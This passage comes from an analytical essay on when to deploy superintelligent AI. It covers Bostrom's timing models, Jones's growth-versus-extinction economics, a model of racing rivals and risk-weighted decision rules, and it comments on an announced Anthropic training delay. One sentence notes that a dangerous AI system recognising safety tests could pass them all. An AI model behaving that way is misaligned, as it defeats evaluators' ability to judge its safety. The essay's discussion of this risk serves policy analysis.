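| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch, while moderate progress favours the longest wait. With an initial risk of 50%, waiting is pointless if research achieves almost nothing, because people would die in the meantime and the launch would be hardly any safer. If research cuts the risk by 90% a year, waiting 1.7 years removes nearly all of it.

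By this formula, someone who gives extinction a 5% probability, the typical AI researcher's figure for an extremely bad outcome, should wait only if safety research can cut the risk by more than about 37% a year. But if success would bring just ten extra years of life, they should wait if research can cut the risk by more than about 7% a year. Likewise, with a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best wait is eight months if success brings 1,400 years of life and almost 16 years if it brings 50.

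Without a settled way to measure the danger, nobody can say whether the past year's safety research reduced it by 1% or by 50%.

Ordinary medical progress would also reduce the harm of waiting. If it raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 100, the eight-month wait would grow to more than eight years. Bostrom agrees that effective anti-ageing treatments could justify much longer delays. A commenter in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that he never estimates how likely such treatments are. Bostrom replied that technical progress in anti-ageing had been slow so far.

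### Valuing distant years less

So far the model gives a year of life a thousand years from now the same weight as next year. Many people care less about the distant future, and economists represent this with a discount rate. At 3% a year, 1,400 expected years count as about 33, and 40 count as about 18. The break-even risk for launching now rather than never then falls from 97% to 44%. This is a large drop for a modest change in one assumption, though 44% is still higher than most experts' estimates of the danger. Discounting also lengthens the best delay in Bostrom's model, from zero to 29 years when the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year.

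A better quality of life has the opposite effect. If life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, the 44% rises to 72% and the 29-year wait disappears. Discounting can then shorten the wait, because impatient people want the better life sooner. With a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the best wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years if life stays as good as it is now, but shortens it from 7.7 to 5.7 years if life becomes twice as good.

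Even if the future would be infinitely good, some risks would be too high to justify launching immediately, because waiting only makes people somewhat less likely to live to see that future. With a 3% discount rate and a risk that falls by 10% a year, waiting is better whenever the risk is above 34%.

Extra years may also add less and less utility. Bostrom allows for this with a curve from health economics on which a life 35 times as long is only about 14 times as good. This changes the best waiting time only slightly. With a 3% discount rate, a doubled quality of life, and a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait grows from 6.7 years to 8.4.

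This curve may understate people's caution. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once. Someone whose preferences matched his curve would also refuse that bet, but would accept one where heads multiplied their remaining years by 2.6. Many people would probably still refuse. Health economists have had no chance to study anyone choosing between 40 years and 1,400, so the right curve for this decision is unknown.

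### A short pause before deployment

Bostrom sums up his practical advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks developers should reach the capability for superintelligence quickly and be prepared to pause briefly before deploying it fully. He reasons that safety researchers will probably learn fastest once they have the actual system to study.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, researchers cut the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months after the system exists, and at 25% a year for the next year. Progress then slows to 5% a year for five years and 2% a year after that. The best pause is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5%, 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80%. Each of these pauses ends exactly when one of the phases he assumed ends. The results illustrate the sensible point that a pause should last as long as research is making fast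 progress, but they aren't evidence of how long that will be.

The same reasoning favours speeding up development. Suppose the technology would normally take ten years to arrive, with the risk starting at 20% and falling by 5% a year. If people could speed up development as much as they liked, they would do best to build the system immediately, pause for 1.3 years and then launch it, 8.7 years ahead of schedule. The risk at launch would be about 10%. Ten years of slower research followed by the same pause would lower it to about 6%, but many people would die in the meantime.

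Bostrom also considers safety tests. In his model, a system fails a test with a probability equal to its current risk, so the tests catch very risky systems but can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. In all eight of his scenarios, using the results to decide when to launch is better than fixing a date in advance. In one of them, though, good results bring the average launch forward by two years and raise the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. Real tests could be less informative than the model's, because a dangerous system that recognised them could pass them all.

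### Certain death for 97% of people

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his model can also represent the expected share of people who die. One reader pointed out that, in the now-or-never model, a 97% risk of killing everyone is therefore exactly as good as certainly killing 97% of people and giving the rest 1,400 years of life. Nearly everyone would find the certain killing abhorrent, but the gamble looks even worse to anyone who cares about the future at all, because the surviving 3% could rebuild, while a failed launch would leave nobody.

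Bostrom replied that he never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. The model shows only that launching raises life expectancy at any risk below 97%, and his later models include more factors. He added that killing people at random may be morally different from allowing technological progress, even if the numbers are the same. Random killing would also leave the survivors and the dead with extremely unequal lives, which many people would object to.

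He is right about what the mathematics shows, but his wording encourages the stronger reading. He labels his table of break-even risks "Acceptable AI-risk", and writes in the abstract that high probabilities of catastrophe are "often worth accepting". The later models have the same problem, because they still measure the prospects of one average person, for whom a 20% chance that everyone dies is no different from a certainty that one person in five will die. Life expectancy is worth knowing, but it can't be the only test of a policy.

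### Consent and unequal stakes

Another commenter, Jan Kulveit, objected that the surgery analogy leaves out the patient's wishes. He compared Bostrom's analysis to a planner adding up everyone's years of life and scheduling the operation. Bostrom answered that patients need to understand the trade-offs before they decide, and that he can describe those trade-offs without settling who should make the decision.

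That is a fair defence of the analysis, but the analogy is still misleading. A heart patient risks one life and can refuse the operation, whereas nobody could opt out of a launch that might kill everyone. The people who would gain most from an early launch would also be risking the lives of people who would rather wait.

The risk a person should accept depends on how long they expect to live. If safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula implies that someone with ten expected years left should want to launch once the risk falls to 48%, while someone with 60 years left should wait until it falls to 13%. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict of interests and thinks that giving priority to the worst off would favour speed, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. But giving people priority for help doesn't normally mean letting them risk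 other people's lives.

Other commenters questioned the outcomes the model assumes. It counts a failed launch as zero further years of life, but a small group that controlled the AI might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If failure were as bad as 1,400 years of life are good, the break-even risk would be 49% instead of 97%. Success might also benefit very few people. If only 1% of people got the treatments that end ageing and everyone else kept their 40 years, the break-even risk would be about 25%.

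### People not yet born

Bostrom reached a very different conclusion in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), where he counted future people as well. He showed that even very long delays to technology can in theory be worthwhile if they lower existential risk. If a good future would last a billion equally valuable years, then reducing the chance of losing it by one percentage point is worth ten million years and would justify a delay of up to that length. A person-affecting view would reject even a hundred-year delay in most cases, because almost everyone now alive would be dead by the end of it. The two views differ this much even when they assume AI is equally dangerous.

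Oliver Habryka, another commenter, argued that a view which ignores future people is no basis for public decisions. If earlier generations had followed it, they could have gambled humanity's survival on slim chances of immortality. He also imagined everyone becoming infertile but otherwise living out happy lives. He thought practically any politician would call that a catastrophe, though nobody would die any sooner.

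Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people in the distant future. Their behaviour is therefore closer to the person-affecting view than to one that gives every possible future person equal weight. He treats the person-affecting view as one part of a more complex ethics.

Both could be right, since someone can care about humanity's future but care more about their own family. Even limited concern for the future changes the answer considerably. One reader reran Bostrom's basic model for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best wait grows from eight months to 11 years. By then the risk is about 6%, and people can still expect to live about 1,000 years.

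The wait grows so much because the eight-month optimum is barely better than longer waits. Waiting five years instead lowers life expectancy by only about 2%, from 1,121 years to 1,094, and reduces the risk of extinction from about 19% to 12%. Someone who cared only about their own lifespan would lose very little by agreeing to the longer wait, and someone who cared about future generations would gain a great deal.

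### Pauses in practice

Bostrom's waiting times assume that somebody can choose the launch date, but nobody has that much control. He lists many ways a real pause could backfire:

- A pause that came too early could make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered.
- Development could move to less scrupulous companies or secret military projects.
- Chips and algorithms could keep improving, so that AI advanced explosively once the pause ended.
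- A worldwide ban could require oppressive enforcement, or become permanent by default.

For these reasons, he says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He doesn't estimate how likely the failures are, so the list is a reason to design a pause carefully rather than evidence that pausing would do more harm than good.

Bostrom thinks one relatively attractive kind of pause is for the leading developer to use up some of its lead over competitors. This needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. It is also likely to be short, because he thinks any lead is currently only a few months.

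Anthropic began something similar in late 2026. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining (the first main stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. The critical essay *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check either date. It accepts that some delay took place, because the company had told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement to investors carries legal risk.

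Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In Bostrom's model, a shorter postponement does less harm, and the benefit of a delay is whatever the extra work on security and alignment achieves. If the risk of a disastrous launch is 10%, a delay that postponed superintelligence by six weeks would have to cut that risk by about a quarter of a percentage point to be worthwhile, because about 7 million people would die in the meantime. If the postponement were two and a half days, a cut of about 0.015 points would be enough.

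The extra work may not achieve even that. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks of AI very small. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, disputes this and considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. In terms of the timing model, they disagree about r, the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If Mowshowitz is right that this kind of work isn't enough, six more weeks of it will reduce the risk only a little.

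The AI Futures Project proposes a much longer delay, holding off superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If superintelligence were otherwise possible today, that would mean waiting about 14 years. In Bostrom's basic model, a wait of that length suits someone who puts the current risk at 80% and expects safety research to cut it by 10% a year. It is also close to the best choice for someone who puts the risk at 20%, expects the same rate of progress, and thinks success would add ten years to people's lives instead of 1,360. A person can therefore support a long delay without thinking the risk is especially high, if they expect smaller benefits from AI.

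## Comparing economic growth with the risk of extinction

Bostrom's model measures both the danger from AI and its main benefit in years of life. Weighing the danger against a gain in wealth is harder, because someone has to decide how much extra money would make up for a chance that everyone dies. *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), by the economist Charles Jones, works out what standard economic assumptions imply about this trade. His results depend less on how much wealth AI creates than on how quickly extra wealth stops improving people's lives.

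### How long to run a dangerous technology

Jones imagines that society can run a powerful AI for T years and then switch it off for good. While it runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and each year there is a probability d that the AI kills everyone. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that society takes the whole risk at the start and, if it survives, enjoys the higher consumption forever.

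Suppose society is considering one more year of AI. If g is 10%, that year gives each person an extra tenth of a year's consumption, every year from then on. It also brings a probability d of losing all those years. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The expected loss is then d × v for each future year, so continuing is worthwhile while g is larger than d × v. Society should stop when:

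v = g/d

The length of the future drops out because the gain and the loss both recur every year.

Maximising expected utility gives the same rule. If c0 is today's consumption and u(c) is the utility of consuming c, society chooses T to maximise the probability of survival multiplied by the utility of what follows:

e^(-dT) × u(c0 × e^(gT))

At the best T, d × u(c) = g × c × u'(c), where u'(c) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. Rearranging gives u(c) / (c × u'(c)) = g/d. The left side is Jones's definition of v(c), the utility of a year of life converted into money and divided by a year's consumption.

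Jones estimates v from the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US government agencies use roughly that figure. Spread over the 40 years that a typical 40-year-old has left, it comes to $250,000 a year. Dividing that by yearly consumption per person, which Jones puts at about $40,000, gives a v of about 6.

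With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, g/d is 10. That is above 6, so society should run the AI until people are rich enough for v to reach 10.

### How quickly extra wealth loses its value

The time this takes depends on the curvature of utility, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. With a curvature of 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same utility. With a curvature of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and with a curvature of 3, a quarter as much. The table gives Jones's results for 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk.

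| Curvature | Best time to run the AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 27% | 2% |

Under log utility, v rises by 4 only after consumption has grown by a factor of e^4, or about 55, which takes 40 years. With a curvature of 2, v equals 7c - 1, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's, so v reaches 10 when c is 11/7, after only 4.5 years. People whose utility has a high curvature soon have more to lose than they could gain from more money.

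If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/d is 5, which is already below 6. Society should then switch the AI off at once, whatever the curvature of utility. Under log utility, this one-point increase in risk cuts the optimal time to run the AI from 40 years to zero. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", so the table illustrates the trade-off and isn't a recommendation.

### What unlimited wealth is worth

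Utility is bounded if no amount of consumption can raise it above a certain level. With a curvature of 2, Jones's utility function is 7 - 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's American average. Death has a utility of 0, a year of life at today's average has a utility of 6, and a year with infinite consumption has a utility of 7. Unlimited wealth would therefore raise the value of a year of life by a sixth, while extinction would reduce it to 0.

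Log utility has no upper bound, so infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this conclusion unappealing and notes that many economists prefer a curvature above 1.

He also built a richer model in which society either adopts AI permanently, with a one-time risk of extinction, or never adopts it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. He discounts the future by another 1% a year, after allowing for births. With a curvature of 2, the value of the future is:

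7 / (0.01 + m) - 1 / (0.01 + m + g)

Here m is the yearly death rate. Without AI, the value is 7/0.02 - 1/0.04 = 325. With AI and 10% growth, the value is 7/0.02 - 1/0.12, or about 342. The break-even risk of extinction is therefore 1 - 325/342, or 4.9%. Infinite growth would raise the value only to 350 and the break-even risk to 7.1%.

AI might also make people live longer. If it halved the death rate to 0.5%, the value would rise to 458 and the break-even risk to 29%. Both rise because the ceiling limits how good a year can be, not how many years people live. The model measures deaths prevented and deaths caused in the same unit, as Bostrom's does.

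The first three rows of this table come from Jones. The last two are new calculations that apply his formula to the expert panel's median forecasts for rapid AI progress, which are 5% growth in advanced economies and a US life expectancy of 95 instead of 85.

| What success brings | Break-even risk, curvature 1.01 | Curvature 2 | Curvature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited wealth at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
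| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| 5% growth | 17% | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| 5% growth and lives 12% longer | 23% | 8.4% | 6.5% |

At the higher curvatures, twelve extra years of life per hundred are worth more than unlimited wealth. But the panel's forecast is far short of Jones's doubling and would justify far less risk. Someone who accepted the 3% chance of extinction that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament would adopt AI on the last row's terms at every curvature. Without the health gains, they would refuse at a curvature of 3 and be nearly indifferent at 2.

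The effect of giving more weight to the distant future depends on whether AI lowers the death rate. When Jones lowered the discount rate in the case of unlimited wealth and a curvature of 2, the break-even risk fell from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI left the death rate unchanged, but rose from 30% to 91% if AI halved it. The 91% is largely due to his assumption of a constant birth rate, under which fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, he found that doubling the length of life justifies a risk of at most 50%.

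Like Bostrom's, these calculations all treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Jones acknowledges that many people see extinction as worse, and that treating it as worse would lower the acceptable risk.

### At what income life stops being worth living

Estimates of curvature mostly come from how people behave with their own money. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that most are above 1, and uses values from 0.7 to 2. It also warns that nobody knows whether these estimates apply to how much extinction risk humanity should accept.

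That paper's break-even risks vary even more than Jones's. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the break-even risk of immediate extinction is 45% under log utility, 0.28% with a curvature of 1.5, and about 0.001% with a curvature of 2. Jones's figure for a curvature of 2 was 4.9%, thousands of times higher, even though he assumed slower growth.

Most of the gap comes from the models setting the value of life to zero at different incomes. The results in *The Economics of p(doom)* imply that people today consume about 47,000 times as much as they need for life to be worth living, so someone who spends $47,000 a year would need only $1 a year. With a curvature of 2, such a person already has almost all the utility that money can provide, so hardly any risk is worth taking for more. If today's consumption were 50 times the minimum, the same formula would give an acceptable risk of about 1%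 for a curvature of 2 and 9% for 1.5.

Jones has the opposite problem. With a curvature of 2, his utility function reaches zero at about $5,700 a year, a seventh of average American consumption. With a curvature of 3, it does so at about $11,000. Billions of people live on less than that, and they don't generally think they would be better off dead. His function may be reasonable for Americans with ordinary incomes, but it can't describe all of humanity, whose survival is at stake.

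### Trying the experts' growth forecast

Jones chose 10% growth as an assumption favorable to AI. With the panel's forecast of 5% growth and a 1% yearly risk, g/d is 5. This is less than 6, so under the simple rule society should stop at once.

This result is fragile. In a later paper, Jones uses $56,000 for yearly consumption per person, which lowers v to about 4.5 if a life is still worth $10 million. At that value of v, the AI should run for a while after all. The result also differs between people, because poorer people gain more from growth. If v is 6 for the average American and the curvature is 2, v is below 5 for anyone who consumes less than about 86% of the American average, so most of the world's people might want to keep running the AI when the average American would stop.

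The result depends most on the 1% annual risk, which is an invented figure. The panel's median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, if progress is rapid, is 10%, or about 0.14% a year. With 5% growth, the ratio of growth to annual risk (g/d) is then about 35. At a curvature of 2, society should run the AI for about 33 years and accept a total risk of nearly 5%. The panel's figure also covers disasters that humanity could survive, so the chance of extinction alone would be lower.

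The simple rule also assumes no growth without AI. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay that extends Jones's model, added 2% growth after the AI is switched off. With nearly log utility, this shortened the optimal time to run the AI from 37 years to 15. The essay also considered a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.9%, with 30% growth once the AI is running. The pause was worthwhile only when the utility function had low curvature, because at higher curvatures people lost more from waiting than they gained from the safer AI.

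The growth and risk estimates used in such a model should come from the same scenario. Jones points out that the AI most likely to transform living standards is also the AI most likely to be dangerous. The panel's 5% growth belongs with its 10% risk because both assume rapid progress. An optimist who combines 10% growth with the superforecasters' 0.38% risk may be counting the benefits of very powerful AI but only the danger of a world without it. A pessimist can make the same mistake by comparing the risk from superintelligence with the modest gains from improved chatbots.

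The economists surveyed in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* gave rapid AI progress by 2030 an average chance of 14%. If they are right, society will probably not face the largest version of the trade-off between growth and extinction risk by then.

### How much to spend on safety

In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?* (2025), Jones assumed that AI will arrive anyway and estimated how much it would be worth paying to make it safer. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the United States' yearly GDP per person of about $85,000. If the risk falls within the next two decades, removing it would be worth roughly 5% of GDP a year over that period. This estimate excludes benefits to future generations.

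Jones compares AI with Covid-19. The disease carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to avoid it, mainly by reducing economic activity. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous. The comparison makes spending a large sum on AI safety seem less absurd, but it can't show that the sum is right. Jones notes that the pandemic was short and that few people think 4% was the ideal amount. People also knew that staying at home would reduce infections, while nobody knows what a similar sum would achieve in AI safety.

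In the central case of his model, Jones guesses that the risk of extinction over the next ten years is 1% and that unlimited spending could remove half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that half, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk (up to 2%), the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the time available. Spending at least 1% of GDP a year was best in 65% of them, and spending nothing was best in 33%.

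The figures in Jones's central case are inconsistent. His formula justifies some spending if a year's GDP would remove at least 15% of the removable risk, which seems easy to meet, but he values eliminating all of that risk at 60% of a year's GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would cost 158% of a year's GDP, more than two and a half times that value, and would remove only part of the risk. In dollars, a year's GDP is $85,000 per person, while cutting the risk by a quarter of a percentage point is worth $25,000.

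The formula appears to count ten years of benefits from the spending but only one year of its cost. If it counted all ten years of cost, the best amount to spend in the central case would be zero. For any spending to be worthwhile, spending a year's GDP would have to remove about 80% of the removable risk, not 15%. By a rough recalculation, spending would be justified in about 15% of the simulations instead of 67%.

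The corrected model still supports large budgets under other assumptions. If the risk over the decade is 5% instead of 1%, the best amount to spend is about 8% of GDP a year. But the panel's median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe reaches 5% only by 2050, and only if progress is rapid. Concern for future generations can also justify a large budget. Jones considers a modest version that triples the value of avoiding extinction, which justifies spending about 2.7% of GDP a year at a 1% risk.

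Smaller budgets are easier to defend if there are good projects to spend them on. In slides from August 2025, Jones called $100 billion, a third of 1% of American GDP, straightforward to justify. At $10 million per life, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. Spending $100 billion is therefore justified if it lowers the risk of extinction by 0.003 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.997%. Well-chosen research could plausibly do that, but no measurement confirms it, and the effectiveness Jones assumes would produce a smaller reduction.

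### Who takes the decision

Jones's models have a single planner who acts for everyone. In practice, a few company heads and political leaders may make the decision, and *The Economics of p(doom)* suggests that their careers show an unusual tolerance for risk. If they value wealth as log utility implies, they might accept a one-in-three chance of extinction on behalf of people who would accept only one in 25.

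Competition can lead even cautious people to take risks that a planner would refuse. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two rivals racing to deploy advanced AI. The winner takes the whole prize if the AI is safe, but both suffer equally if it is not. The table uses invented numbers to show the expected result for one rival when the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10 and the AI has an 80% chance of being safe.

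| What happens | If a catastrophe costs each rival 500 | If it costs each rival 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| This rival deploys first | -30 | -130 |
| The other rival deploys first | -100 | -200 |
| Neither deploys | 0 | 0 |

Both rivals would be best off if neither deployed, but a rival who expects the other to deploy does better by deploying first. The advantage of going first is 70 in both columns, even though the cost of the catastrophe doubles, because each rival bears that cost whoever causes it. A planner who added up both rivals' results would deploy only if the prize was worth at least 262.5, while a rival in the race would deploy for any prize above 12.5.

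Fear of the technology can speed up the race. If each rival believes that its AI has an 80% chance of being safe and the other's only 70%, going first also seems to reduce the danger. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 500, this belief adds 50 to the advantage of deploying first, and if it counts as a loss of 1,000, the belief adds 100. Tan concludes that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race by itself and might accelerate it.

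These results depend on each rival expecting the other to deploy regardless. If holding back would persuade the other to do the same, the choice would be between -30 and 0, and a worse catastrophe would make restraint more attractive. Tan contrasts his model with a 2025 RAND study of the period before a race begins. In that study, cooperation can last if the expected harm is greater than the advantage of being first. Tan believes the United States and China are already in a race that neither can expect the other to leave, but he doesn't estimate the prize or the harm from a catastrophe for either country.

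Tan's proposed remedies change what the rivals stand to win or lose. One would require a developer to deposit money before deployment and forfeit it if the AI lacks an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice each rival's loss from a catastrophe to make the rivals as cautious as the planner, and Tan admits that nobody could pay this if the catastrophe were global ruin. Another remedy is to guarantee the loser a share of the prize. If the loss from a catastrophe is 500, a share of about 48% would remove the incentive to deploy before a planner would. The rivals would have to trust this guarantee in advance, even though a winner with overwhelming power might later refuse to pay.

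## Rules that give the worst case extra weight

Bostrom and Jones both multiply each outcome by its probability and add up the results, so a 1% chance of losing everything counts a hundredth as much as losing it for certain. Some philosophers think the worst case may reasonably count for more than that, even when everyone knows the odds. Others think nobody knows the odds of an AI catastrophe well enough to multiply by them. Both groups have proposed rules that deliberately give the worst case extra weight, and in the worked example with invented numbers, those rules often lead to a different choice.

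### Extra weight when the odds are known

The best-developed rule for known odds is risk-weighted expected utility, which the philosopher Lara Buchak explains in *Risk and Tradeoffs* (2014). The value of an option with two possible outcomes is:

worst + r(q) × (best - worst)

Here q is the probability of the better outcome. The risk function r, which may differ from person to person, turns that probability into a weight between 0 and 1. If r(q) equals q, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(q) is q squared, a coin toss for $0 or $100 is worth only $25, even to someone who values every dollar equally. With this function, a gamble is worth the average of what someone would get by playing it twice and keeping the worse result.

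Suppose that the technology in the worked example has a 2% chance of being dangerous. The better outcome then has a probability of 98%, and 0.98 squared is 0.9604:

- Building now: -1000 + 0.9604 × 1100 = 56.4
- Building after a delay: -60 + 0.9604 × 140 = 74.5
- Never building: 0

Building now has a slightly higher expected value than delaying, at 78 against 77.2. A government with this risk function should delay, even though its beliefs and values are the same. It should build now only if the risk is below about 1%, rather than 2.1%, and should never build if the risk is above 35%, rather than 57%.

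The same function lowers the break-even risk in Bostrom's now-or-never comparison from 97% to 83%, which most people still wouldn't call cautious. If success brings only 50 years of life, the function lowers the break-even risk from 20% to 11%.

When there are more than two outcomes, Buchak starts with the worst and adds each improvement over the previous outcome, multiplied by the weight for the chance of doing at least that well. A gamble with a 50% chance of $1, a 25% chance of $2 and a 25% chance of $4 pays $2 on average. If each weight is the square of the chance, the gamble is worth $1 + 0.25 × $1 + 0.0625 × $2, or about $1.38.

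With squared weights, a 1% chance of the worst case counts as about 2%, but a 1% chance of the best case counts as only 0.01%, so someone with this risk function would never buy a lottery ticket for the money. Psychologists measured a different weighting in ordinary gamblers, who gave extra weight to small chances of both very good and very bad outcomes.

### Is the extra weight reasonable?

Buchak's defence begins with two people who prefer a sure $50 to a coin toss for $100. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he would rather be sure of something than risk getting nothing. Expected utility theory can explain both preferences only by assuming that extra money is worth less to each of them. In Buchak's view, Bob has made no mistake about the odds or about what money is worth to him. He also had to decide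 how far to risk a worse result for the chance of a better one, and she thinks reasonable people can make that decision differently.

In Jones's models, every cautious person is an Alice, because the curvature of utility is the only source of caution. The economist Matthew Rabin showed that this assumption implies an absurd degree of caution, which hardly anyone has. If curvature alone makes someone refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount, however large.

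In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais devised two choices that people usually answer in a way no curvature of utility can explain. The first is between a 10% chance of $5 million and an 11% chance of $1 million. The second is between $1 million for sure and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most people take the 10% chance of $5 million in the first choice and the sure million in the second. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first answer implies that 10% of the utility of $5 million is more than 11% of the utility of $1 million, and the second implies that it is less. With squared weights, both answers make sense for anyone who thinks $5 million is between about 1.2 and 3 times as good as $1 million.

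Critics reply that people who follow such a rule will break their own plans. Suppose a woman with squared weights thinks $5 million is twice as good as $1 million. She has an 89% chance of receiving $1 million. Otherwise, she can choose between a sure $1 million and a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. Beforehand, she plans to take the sure million, because that guarantees her $1 million whatever happens. But if she reaches the choice, the gamble is worth 1.65 times as much to her as the sure million, so she takes the gamble instead. A government could likewise resolve to stop an AI project at a certain stage, then find when it gets there that its rule favours continuing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), inconsistency over time is the most widely discussed worry about these theories. Another worry is that people who follow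 them will sometimes turn down free information.

Defenders of expected utility can also describe the outcomes more fully. Someone who turns down a sure million for a gamble and loses ends up with regret as well as nothing, which is worse than just having nothing. Pettigrew (2020) argued in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory* that expected utility theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory can. But without limits on how people describe outcomes, expected utility theory rules out almost no choices.

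Repeated bets weaken the practical case for cautious rules. With squared weights, one coin toss that pays $100 or nothing is worth $25, but a hundred independent tosses taken together are worth about $47 each, close to the average of $50. A government that makes many separate bets on new technologies therefore has little reason to be cautious about each one. This argument fails for a bet that could end the series, such as one that risks extinction, because no later bet could make up for the loss.

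### Pettigrew's argument about extinction

In a later paper, *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022), Pettigrew assumed that Buchak's rule was correct and reached a conclusion that almost nobody would accept. He considered four possible futures for humanity and measured their value in years of extremely happy human life, assuming that a year of the worst misery is as bad as a year of extreme happiness is good. The last column shows the weight each future gets if r(q) is q to the power of 1.5. This function is only moderately cautious, since it makes a coin toss for $100 worth about $35.

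| Future | Value | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^11 | About 99% | About 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% | 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | -10^19 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

Suppose a donation lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000 and raises the other three probabilities in proportion. Its expected value is about a billion years of happy life, because the long happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one. With the weights in the table, the miserable future counts almost five times as much as the happy one. Under this rule, making both more likely is therefore harmful, and a donation that makes extinction slightly more likely is better.

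Pettigrew varied several assumptions, and the result held whatever the initial probability of extinction. Making the happy future more than about 2.5 times as good reversed the result at this level of caution, but not for slightly more cautious people.

The result also depends on the long happy future being extremely unlikely. Most of the change comes from the weight on happiness, which falls by a factor of more than 300, while the weight on misery rises by only half. If both futures become more probable but the happy one stays a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, the same formula makes preventing extinction the better choice again once the happy future has more than a 1-in-10,000 chance. With squared weights, the threshold is 1 in 100. Many people who work to prevent extinction would put the chance of the happy future above 1 in 100.

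Even someone who accepts the numbers has better options than extinction. Any given reduction in the probability of a miserable future does more good if it makes a good future more likely than if it makes extinction more likely. There is also no realistic way to bring about the quiet, painless end that Pettigrew imagines. War or reckless technology could kill everyone, but either could also leave survivors in lasting misery. Pettigrew doesn't recommend acting on the argument and says he doesn't know what conclusion to draw from it.

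Part of Pettigrew's paper matters more for AI policy because it concerns people who choose for others. He imagines a climber leading eight people roped together towards a summit. All of them agree on the odds and on how bad an injury would be, but five would go on and three would turn back. He thinks the leader should turn back. Buchak had proposed that when someone's attitude to risk is unknown, we should choose for them as the most cautious reasonable person would. Pettigrew finds this too strict, because a tiny chance that someone is very cautious would then determine the choice. He notes that a government may build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable people think the dangers outweigh the benefits. He would give cautious people extra weight without letting them veto a decision.

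This is relevant to the complaint that Bostrom's patient never consented to the operation. If Pettigrew is right, a majority in favour of an early launch might not be enough to justify it. The principle is harder to apply to people not yet born, since the choice affects who will exist and therefore whose attitudes to risk count. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen argues in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long run future* that no known method of combining people's attitudes gives acceptable results when the population can vary.

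### Choosing without trusted probabilities

All of this assumes that people have a probability they are willing to use. Under deep uncertainty, they can still compare the outcomes. The table applies several rules to the worked example. Lower numbers are better for minimax regret, and higher numbers are better for the other rules.

| Rule | Build now | Build after a delay | Never build | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
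| Maximin: best worst case | -1000 | -60 | 0 | Never build |
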